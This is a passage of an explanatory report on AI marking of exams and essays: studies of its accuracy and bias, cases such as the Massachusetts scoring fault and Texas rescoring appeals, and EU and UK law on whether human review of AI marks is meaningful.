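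The AUC also doesn't reflect how common errors are, which affects how useful a flag is. Planted errors made up about a quarter of the scores in the analysis, so roughly 59% of the experts' flags were right. If the experts performed equally well on 600 exam marks, 30 of them wrong, they would catch about 13 errors and raise 57 false alarms, so only 19% of their flags would be right. In practice they might catch fewer than 13, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

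### Experts who doubted a score and did nothing

The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their rating.

However, the experts were often right to leave their ratings alone. They had already rated each video themselves, so an expert who distrusted the AI's score could reject it by doing nothing. In a marking system that releases the AI's mark unless a teacher changes it, a teacher who doubts the mark but does nothing lets it stand. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts would have corrected the AI's score if it had been the default.

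The figures on revisions are also hard to reconcile. Dong and colleagues report that experts revised 17% of 960 ratings on correct scores, or about 163, but that the changes affected only 19% of the 80 scores, or about 15. Twelve experts rated each score, so where any expert revised a rating, about nine in ten must have done so. Such agreement would be surprising, because the experts otherwise seldom changed their minds.

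On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. One researcher had set the reference ratings while viewing the AI's commentary, which may have favoured the AI. Using only the experts' unaided ratings as the reference reduces the improvement to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The experiment also had no group that rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

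The AI found at least one error that all 12 experts had missed, in which the narrator of a biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. One expert admitted to not knowing enough to judge. Someone who doesn't know enough to spot the narrator's mistake would probably also accept a similar mistake from the AI.

### When an AI marks more harshly than people do

The Greek teachers deferred more to harsh AI marks, which would matter more if AI systems tended to mark harshly. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found this tendency in a university course that required mathematical proofs. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system based on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked 30 students' answers to the hardest question on an assignment, which had five parts that built on each other. They worked independently and chose from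 a fixed set of descriptions of an answer's quality.

| Markers compared | Agreement, all parts | Agreement, last part |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate | 87% | 93% |
| Graduate and AI | 67% | 33% |
| Undergraduate and AI | 63% | 33% |

When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed a mistake. When they disagreed with the AI, the AI had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. The AI also marked students down for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor.

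A reviewer would find some of these errors hard to spot from the AI's comment, because the comment could correctly describe a gap in the proof even though the AI had deducted the wrong number of marks for it. A teacher who confirmed that the gap existed might accept the mark without asking whether the course required that step.

The AI's comments were often useful. Another 13 assistants ranked feedback without knowing who had written it. When both human markers had commented on an answer, the new assistants put the AI's feedback first in 28 of 81 rankings and the graduate assistants' first in 25. When neither marker had commented, the new assistants preferred to write their own feedback in 60 of 112 rankings, partly because the AI wrote too much about answers that were largely correct. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that AI point out possible problems for a person to consider instead of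 choosing the final mark.

Because the assistants marked independently, the study does not show how they would have responded to the AI's marks. The graduate assistants and the AI gave different marks on 49 of the 150 parts, so a conscientious graduate reviewer who questioned every mark they would have given differently might have to question about a third of them. The two human markers also disagreed with each other on 20 parts, so a disagreement with the AI does not always mean the AI was wrong. The study covers one question in one course and one AI system, and other systems may be more lenient.

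### A full marking load

None of these experiments gave a teacher hundreds of AI marks with a few errors hidden among them, and no published experiment appears to have done so. *EduPanel* comes closest of the experiments here, with 120 scores per expert, but its errors were common and its experts had formed their own opinions first.

Studies of AI marking under more realistic conditions address different questions. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares human and AI marks on handwritten university exams. A review of differences of half a mark or more led to 19 adjustments, in 8 of 20 papers. The differences showed reviewers where to look, but a teacher who has only the AI's mark gets no such signal. Comparing marks also can't reveal an error that both markers made. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on an AI that examined 247 students in 546 sittings,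 but nobody reviewed the grades before the system recorded them.

A trial by Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, had educators review AI feedback as part of their work. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports Jisc's concern that educators might just scan the work and the feedback before moving on. This is evidence about how the check can deteriorate, but it does not show how often educators catch AI errors.

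Such an experiment is difficult partly because it needs so many answers. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 errors. If 5% of marks are wrong, reviewers have to check 1,920 answers, which takes 32 hours at a minute each. If 1% are wrong, they have to check 9,600 answers, which takes 160 hours. Differences between reviewers would raise these numbers. Making errors more common reduces the work, but gives reviewers more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary batch would.

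A later trial from the Greek team could fill some of the other gaps. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work, some with an AI's suggestion and some without. The accuracy of the suggestions would also vary, so the trial could measure false alarms as well as missed errors. The registration, last updated in October 2025, gives no results. Each teacher would spend about nine minutes on the trial, which is still far less than an afternoon of marking.

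## AI marking in use

Universities are still testing whether AI can mark essays, while some American states already rely on software to score most of the writing in their school tests. Together, they provide evidence on how often AI marks differ from a person's and who finds the errors that a human check misses.

### How closely AI marks match lecturers' marks

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, produced by a project led from the University of Cambridge, compared AI marks with the official marks on 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The essays came from 125 student volunteers, who had submitted them for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried 27 sets of instructions with each of three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6). They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best instructions, then averaged the three models'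 marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree band as the official mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference (marks out of 100) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The degree bands are First (usually 70 and above), Upper Second (60s), Lower Second (50s), Third (40s) and Fail. The AI chose the same band as the lecturers for about 44% of all 761 essays.

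Quadratic weighted kappa measures how far apart two sets of marks are, compared with how far apart they would be if someone shuffled one set at random:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference after shuffling).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers suspect that results differed between the three universities because their ranges of grades differed. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote all the essays in exam halls, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. A narrow range makes the band easier to guess. If 60% of essays deserved an Upper Second, a program that gave every essay 65 would choose the right band 60% of the time without reading any of them.

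But a narrow range should also lower kappa, because shuffling marks that are close together changes little, so the same errors count for more. Yet Cambridge also had the highest kappa. The AI may have been better at marking the Cambridge essays, or lecturers there may have marked more consistently. OpRaise advises each university to test a system on its own essays before using it, and expects that later models could soon be accurate enough.

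In a smaller study reported by Times Higher Education, William Kay of Cardiff University and his co-authors had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays under four sets of instructions. ChatGPT's average was higher than the human average in all but one case, and the two marks for one essay differed by 40 points out of 100. Overall marks were fairly close on average, but marks for individual criteria were much further apart. Errors on different criteria can cancel out in the total, so a reviewer who checks only the total may approve a mark that the AI reached for the wrong reasons.

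### Marks pulled towards the middle

Both studies found that AI tended to mark weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly. In the OpRaise data, every model marked essays with an official mark of 75 several points lower on average, and those with a 50 several points higher. The AI's marks and the lecturers' marks matched on average somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s.

A second human marker would produce some of the same pattern. An essay may have received 75 partly because its first marker was generous, so another lecturer would probably give it a little less. But a second lecturer's marks would normally be about as spread out as the first's, whereas the spread of the AI marks was only 47% to 82% of the lecturers', depending on the model and the university. Instructions designed to correct this did not remove it. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove it either,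 because the models all erred in the same direction.

Suppose an AI moves every mark a third of the way towards 60.

| Correct mark | AI's mark | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | 72 | Still a First |
| 72 | 68 | A First becomes an Upper Second |
| 66 | 64 | None |
| 54 | 56 | None |
| 38 | 45 | A Fail becomes a Third |

The six-point error on the best essay does not change the student's degree band, but the four-point error on the next one loses the student a First. This AI would deny a First to every essay worth 70 to 74 and pass every essay worth 30 to 39. Random errors partly cancel out over the many essays in a degree, but these would not, since a student whose essays are all worth 72 would get 68 each time.

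OpRaise concludes that AI is least accurate at the boundaries that matter most, between a First and an Upper Second and between a pass and a fail. The problem is smaller at the boundary of 60, where the AI's marks and the lecturers' agree on average, although a random error can still move an essay across it.

A reviewer would find these errors hard to notice. A mark of 68 looks ordinary in any batch, and a lecturer who would have given 72 may put the difference down to academic judgement, since four points is less than the average gap even at Cambridge. An exam office would have to compare the spread of the AI's marks with last year's, because the raised and lowered marks cancel out in the average. Sending every mark within two points of a boundary to a second marker would catch the 68 but not the failing essay, because the AI's mark of 45 falls outside that range.

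The AI models also gave somewhat higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary. These features were almost unrelated to the lecturers' marks. They could also mislead a hurried reviewer, who would see little reason to look closely at a long, fluent essay with a good mark.

### How much do human markers disagree?

Lecturers' marks are an imperfect standard. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* covers school tests that the state shares with Massachusetts. When two people independently scored the same short reading answers from 0 to 3, they gave identical scores 57% to 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.67. On maths questions, they gave identical scores 70% to 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.98.

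The kappa of 0.61 for Cambridge essays is about the same as the kappa between two people on the reading answers, though kappas from different tests are only loosely comparable. OpRaise also found agreement at Cambridge close to the level expected between human markers, and lower agreement at the other two universities.

Software can do much better when it is trained on many marked answers. Rhode Island scores school essays with a program called PEG. Unlike a chatbot, it measures about 850 features of an essay, from spelling mistakes to the smoothness of its transitions, and learns which of them go with higher scores. Its developers aimed to train it on about 2,000 human-scored answers to each question. On essays held back for testing, its agreement with a human scorer, measured by kappa, was 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.77 to 0.96 between two people. However, the developers wanted at least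 200 answers at every score, and such an even spread tends to raise kappa. A university lecturer who sets a new essay question each year has no such collection of marked answers for training the software.

### What AI marking offers

Human marking is slow and tiring. Copeland (2026) calculates in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that a lecturer who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words about each has read and written 85,000 words, nearly the length of George Orwell's *1984*. Northeastern University's *AI meets the grade*, a favourable account of the university's own tool, quotes a human marker who felt guilty about being harsh and often compared a student's grade with previous students' grades.

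Students who submit equally good work should not get different marks because one script was at the bottom of the pile. An AI that receives each essay separately can't be influenced by the previous one. When the OpRaise researchers had AI models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

An AI that gives 68 every time to an essay worth 72 is consistent but wrong. A tired marker's errors vary from script to script, while a fault in the software can affect a whole year group. An exam board that finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once, but adding a second AI may not help find it, because the three models in the OpRaise study agreed with one another more than with the lecturers.

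Automated scoring can save a lot of money. Texas uses it in its state tests, known as STAAR. The state education agency estimates that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune report. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students taking the reading tests. Hand scoring would also delay results. Massachusetts was attracted partly by the speed of automated scoring when it investigated the method in *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

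Some organisations keep people involved by using software for only part of the score. ACT, which runs an American university admissions test, began using its own software in 2022 for one of the two scores that some essays receive (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026, *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*).

### Wrong scores in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses automated scoring for the essays in its school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, describes how people check this scoring. In grades 3 to 8, a computer gives the first score, and trained scorers give 10% of answers a second, "read-behind" score. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay once.

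Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) describes how that check failed to prevent about 1,400 wrong scores. In the summer of 2025 the state sent preliminary results to school districts and gave them time to report problems. In mid-July a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't match the students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she thought it deserved 6.

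The state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. Score distributions were also rechecked in randomly selected batches. The state said the problem was resolved in early August, before families normally receive full reports in the autumn.

The state blamed a "temporary technical issue" that affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%, across 145 districts. It also said this averaged one or two students per affected district. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

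Whether the second read could have caught the fault depends on how the state chose the 10%. If people read a random tenth of all 750,000 essays, they would have seen about 140 of the wrong scores. But scorers also disagree with a computer when nothing has gone wrong. Even if they agreed with it on 95% of the other essays they read, there would have been more than 3,700 ordinary disagreements. Checking for large gaps should reveal a change from 0 to 6, but would miss a one-point error. Correcting those 140 scores would still have left about 1,260 wrong until someone traced the cause.

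If the 10% was not random, the second read may have had no chance of catching the wrong scores. According to Rhode Island's report, people read only the essays that PEG was least confident about and those it had flagged for other reasons, which produced no pairs of human and machine scores to compare. Under that design, a wrong score that PEG was confident about would not have been checked unless the essay was flagged for another reason. Massachusetts shares its tests with Rhode Island, but a Massachusetts spokesperson described the 10% as a way to compare scores and check for discrepancies, so it is unclear which account fits the essays in Lowell.

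Under Rhode Island's rules, an essay could also bypass the reviewers if its text fields arrived empty, because the system automatically recorded the answer as blank. A file transfer fault could, in principle, give a good essay a zero in this way. Such a fault would not explain the errors of one and two points, and the state has not confirmed it as a cause.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of essays may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. The teacher knew what these students could write, an advantage that a larger sample would not give a scorer. The zero was also unusually easy to notice. If the fault had only turned sixes into fives, the teacher might have had no reason to complain.

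### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

Universities also use AI-based detection software to estimate whether a student's text came from an AI. A false positive can start a misconduct case against a student who did nothing wrong.

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI (Y94, 2025). *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) gives the figure as about 6,000 students. The university relied on a Turnitin detector, although the company had warned that it might be inaccurate and should not be the only basis for action against a student.

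The university investigated the referrals itself. NDTV reported that the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report highlighting suspicious text, and that students had to prove their innocence. Students said the university ignored or dismissed their complaints. One nursing student, Madeleine, spent six months under investigation with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for graduate jobs. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) mentions news reports of the same burden of proof at other universities and schools.

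Deputy vice-chancellor Tania Broadley called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, which would be about 1,500 if there were 6,000 referrals. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

The share of innocent students may be higher or lower than a quarter. The university may have dropped some cases against students who had cheated because it lacked evidence, and it may have upheld others because innocent students could not prove that they wrote their own work. An examiner can read an essay to see whether it deserves a 6, but the essay alone rarely shows who wrote it. A careful investigator with only the essay and the detector's report therefore can't reliably tell whether a flag is wrong, so the outcome in doubtful cases depends on who has the burden of proof. *AI in academic investigations*,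 by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, recommends that students be able to challenge AI-generated evidence and understand how the software produced it.

### Who owns an AI-assisted mark?

Most rules and proposals for AI marking make a person responsible for the result. Ofqual does not let exam boards in England use AI as the sole means of deciding a mark. The advisory board, staff and students consulted for OpRaise all held that AI should never determine a final university mark. Jim Dickinson writes in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026) that university working groups usually propose having the AI mark first and an academic check the mark and sign it off.

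Dickinson argues that universities could lose a legal protection under this arrangement. Students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but the Higher Education Act 2004 prevents it from considering matters of academic judgement. A student therefore can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved 72 instead of 68.

The adjudicator defines academic judgement as one for which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The adjudicator can also examine the facts of a case and the fairness of the process. Dickinson says that who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. If an academic merely approved the AI's 68, the student could argue that no expert formed the judgement the law protects.

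Dickinson supports this with an Ofqual working paper from January 2026, which warns that people reviewing AI marks may anchor on them, as the Greek teachers seem to have done. The paper also notes that AI marking brings no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every answer. On his argument, AI saves time only when the academic skips the thinking, and the judgement is then no longer the academic's own.

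A lecturer who reads the whole essay and agrees with the AI's mark has still formed a judgement, and may save time by using the AI to draft feedback. But the university would find it hard to prove that the lecturer had read the essay and formed that judgement.

In a case the adjudicator published in July 2025, a business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The adjudicator thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool's result. A marker who had used AI would have to give a different account. A log showing that the essay was open for only 40 seconds would undermine any claim to have read it.

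Dickinson infers his conclusion from the rules and cites no ruling on a mark that an academic reached with AI. Universities could reduce the risk by having the academic mark the essay before seeing the AI's mark, which the Ofqual paper says avoids anchoring. But weaker protection could help students, who would be able to challenge marks that the law now prevents them from challenging.

### Errors that appeals find

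In Texas, appeals have become a large-scale check on marking. Since December 2023 the state has used software to score written answers, and people review about a quarter of the scores. School districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. KSAT reports that requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, or about 21% of the number of requests.

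Rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all written answers in the reading tests, but the error rate may be higher, because nobody asked for most of the others to be rescored. When requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, the number of corrections doubled, which suggests that the 2025 appeals missed many answers that had been scored too low.

Computers had given 58% of the scores that rose on rescoring in 2026, and people had given the rest. But computers score roughly three quarters of the answers, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, so districts won increases on human scores about twice as often as on computer scores, relative to the number of each. This doesn't show that people mark less accurately, because they may get the harder answers, as they do in Rhode Island, and districts don't choose tests for rescoring at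 random.

A higher score on appeal may also reflect only a difference of opinion between scorers. The two people who scored each reading answer in Rhode Island disagreed about 40% of the time. If a second score is as likely to be higher as lower, about 20% of answers would gain marks when rescored, even if neither scorer had made a clear mistake. That is close to the 21% in Texas. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but a successful appeal is weak evidence that the original scorer, human or machine, was at fault.

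Money and school ratings influence which scores districts challenge. A district pays $50 for each rescored test whose score does not change. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests and 34% received higher scores, so it would have paid nearly $170,000 for the rest. It estimated that its appeals and the state's own rescoring together improved the ratings of five schools. North East, a district in San Antonio, requested no rescoring after deciding that appeals would not improve its scores or ratings. Another San Antonio district, Northside, used a model to choose which schools' tests to submit, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). It sent 60 tests from one school, and three reached a higher performance level.

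A new Texas law requires the state to rescore certain reading tests by hand, even without an appeal, from the 2027–28 school year. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced an early start in December 2025 for students one point below a boundary. This helps students whose district wouldn't pay for an appeal. One district then submitted tests that were two points short. A student in the middle of a performance level is still unlikely to get a second reading, even if the score is badly wrong.

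Neither system checks for scores that are too high, which students have little reason to contest. If an AI pulls marks towards the middle, a student who got 68 for an essay worth 72 may appeal, but one who got 45 for an essay worth 38 almost certainly won't. The university therefore won't hear about failing essays that its AI passed.

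## What the law requires of the reviewer

Appeals miss many wrong marks, so it matters how the law requires marks to be checked before they take effect. Two European Union laws apply to that check. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The UK has its own version of the GDPR but no equivalent of the AI Act.

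### Which marking systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education (reproduced in Media & Learning, 2026): deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone can receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies a system as high-risk if it proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation. A program that only averages existing marks can be exempt, and so can a tool that looks for unusual patterns in grades teachers have already given. The classification therefore depends partly on whether the teacher or the software marks first. These exemptions do not apply to any system that profiles people.

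Software that detects plagiarism by comparing homework with a database falls outside the category for prohibited behaviour, because students do the work unsupervised. The AI-writing detector at Australian Catholic University might fall outside it for the same reason, although the Commission's example does not cover such detectors.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human check, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems. These guidelines are not binding, as *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

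The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still gave the later date for one of these duties. State schools may have until August 2030 for systems they already use, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists that deadline for existing systems intended for public authorities.

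### Supplier, employer and reviewer

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The marking examples below are illustrations.

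| Ability | Example in marking |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know that it marks strong essays too harshly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a proposed 6 can make an answer look middling |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a confidence score refers to the mark or to the reading of the handwriting |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change the 6 to an 8 |
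| Intervene in or stop the system | Halt marking when good essays start receiving zeros |

A duty to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias is weaker than a duty to make sure they resist it. The Greek teachers deferred to harsh AI marks even though they had a low opinion of AI graders, and reminders to verify made no significant difference to Skitka's simulated flight crews.

Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control. Separate checks make sense because Skitka's two-person crews shared the task and did no better than one person.

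Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A school would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The Polish employment offices where managers discouraged or prohibited overrides would have struggled to meet that standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed poses a serious risk, they must suspend its use.

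Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. In the earlier example, telling every student would raise the share of missed errors that lead to a complaint from 7.2% to 12%, if nothing else changed.

A school can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose as one way this can happen. A school that turned a general chatbot into an exam marker might therefore have to design the oversight as well as supply the reviewers.

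Neither article places a duty on the reviewer personally. A teacher who approves 600 marks without reading the answers may break the terms of their employment, but the Act's duties fall on the school and the supplier.

### When a human step is too thin

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An exam board that wanted AI alone to decide final marks would need one of these exceptions. Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, so the board has a reason to claim that someone took part.

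European data protection authorities say in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. For an exam mark, that presumably includes the student's answer. The guidelines give university admissions as an example of a decision with significant effects, so a final exam mark could well qualify, but a weekly quiz mark probably would not.

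In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). After a lender refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

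The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain it. The same reasoning could apply to exams. If universities reject almost every applicant below a certain grade, a grade set by AI could count as the automated decision even though an admissions tutor sends the rejection.

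The Court did not specify how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing strongly on it. A percentage would be a poor test for marking, since Ana, the perfect reviewer in the earlier example, accepted 95% of the AI's marks. A court would need evidence of what each reviewer read and considered in order to distinguish her from someone who approves everything unread.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls. A teacher who opens every answer but starts from the AI's mark of 6 has probably done enough to take the decision outside Article 22, even though the AI may have determined the final mark.

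Baum and Laux say that Article 22 naturally reads as requiring a person to take part in each decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. They argue that good monitoring can therefore protect people better than approving every output as a formality, but only if the monitor has useful signals to follow.

### The UK's test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the word "meaningful" into the law itself. It replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it allows ministers to specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

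The EU and the UK differ more in what happens when an organisation fails the test than in the test itself. In the EU, an organisation can make a decision without human involvement only if one of the three exceptions applies. In the UK, it can usually do so provided it tells people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British exam board therefore risks less by admitting that its human check is superficial, but it may also have less reason to make the check meaningful.

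Whether a decision counts as automated can depend on where people take part in it, a question raised by a 2020 dispute over exam grades in England. After the pandemic closed schools, Ofqual used a statistical model to set A-level grades, and about 39% were lower than teachers had proposed. Ofqual maintained that this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. The government abandoned the model's grades within days in favour of the teachers', so that argument was never tested in a ruling on the final results.

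Teachers had ranked their students and proposed grades before the model ran. The 2025 Act refers to involvement in *taking* the decision, which arguably requires more than supplying information for it. On that reading, Ofqual would have needed to show that someone could reconsider a student's grade after the model produced it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on oversight that the evidence suggests people mostly can't perform.

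On his account, the harm goes beyond missed errors. A government can defend adopting an algorithm too flawed to use on its own by promising that a person will correct it, even if the person can't. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green proposes that institutions show oversight works before relying on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this approach to remedy weaknesses in the Act.

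The experiments described earlier support Green's demand for evidence better than a general claim that people can't do the task. Reviewers missed most of the silent defects in code, but human review greatly reduced serious errors in speech-recognition notes. An agency can't tell how well its own reviewers will do without testing them.

An exam board could more easily spare the time for such a test than a single school could. The checking might take the 32 hours calculated earlier. The board would also need to compare reviewed AI marks with ordinary human marking, because human markers make mistakes too, and applying a standard of proof only to the AI could keep a worse system in place.

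The AI Act includes a limited version of Green's first step. Before using most Annex III systems, public bodies must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights and describe how humans will oversee them. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to notify a regulator of the results, but the Act does not require them to show that reviewers catch errors or to get public approval.

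### A hearing, reasons and a person to address

Human review can be valuable even if it catches few errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price treat correcting errors as only one of several roles a person can have in an automated decision. Others include justifying the decision and respecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who loses a university place may reasonably want to speak to a person who can listen, give reasons and change the result.

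The law gives people affected by a decision some rights that are separate from routine review. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will let people ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions that significantly affect them.

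A hearing can also uncover errors that a reviewer would miss. In the earlier coursework appeal, the student could have mentioned the email that the AI's summary left out.

However, this reply is a better argument for access to a capable person than for a quick check of every output. A teacher who approved a mark in 20 seconds can't give good reasons for it without going back to the student's answer. And a hearing helps only students who ask for one. An exam board can have good reason to offer hearings, but it can't use them as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

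### Numbers the rules do not set

The AI Act, the GDPR and the UK Act set no minimum detection rate or maximum workload for reviewers, and none of them requires a specific test of whether reviewers catch errors. The AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, but not how accurate the people checking it are. A school might therefore know how many wrong marks to expect from the AI, but not how many of them its reviewers will leave uncorrected.

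The Act requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14, but they need not measure how often a reviewer detects errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing does not easily fit a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but this does not show whether anyone would recognise when to press it.

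Technical standards could make the duty more specific. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on human oversight published by Germany's standards body, has clauses titled "Overload and conflict" and "Testing for automation bias". Providers that follow the final version might therefore have to address both workload and testing. The German public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to a finished standard, systems that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers could still comply another way.

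The draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it would not necessarily settle how many marks a school can give one teacher to check. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers all types of organisation but offers only guidance. The Commission also plans guidelines on complying with the high-risk duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

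A supplier could set a workload limit itself, in its instructions for use. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources but also requires them to follow those instructions. If the instructions required at least a minute per answer, a school that allowed 20 seconds would be in breach. But the supplier would have a commercial reason to leave the limit out, because including it would make the product look slower and more expensive to use.

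## Ways to make the check work

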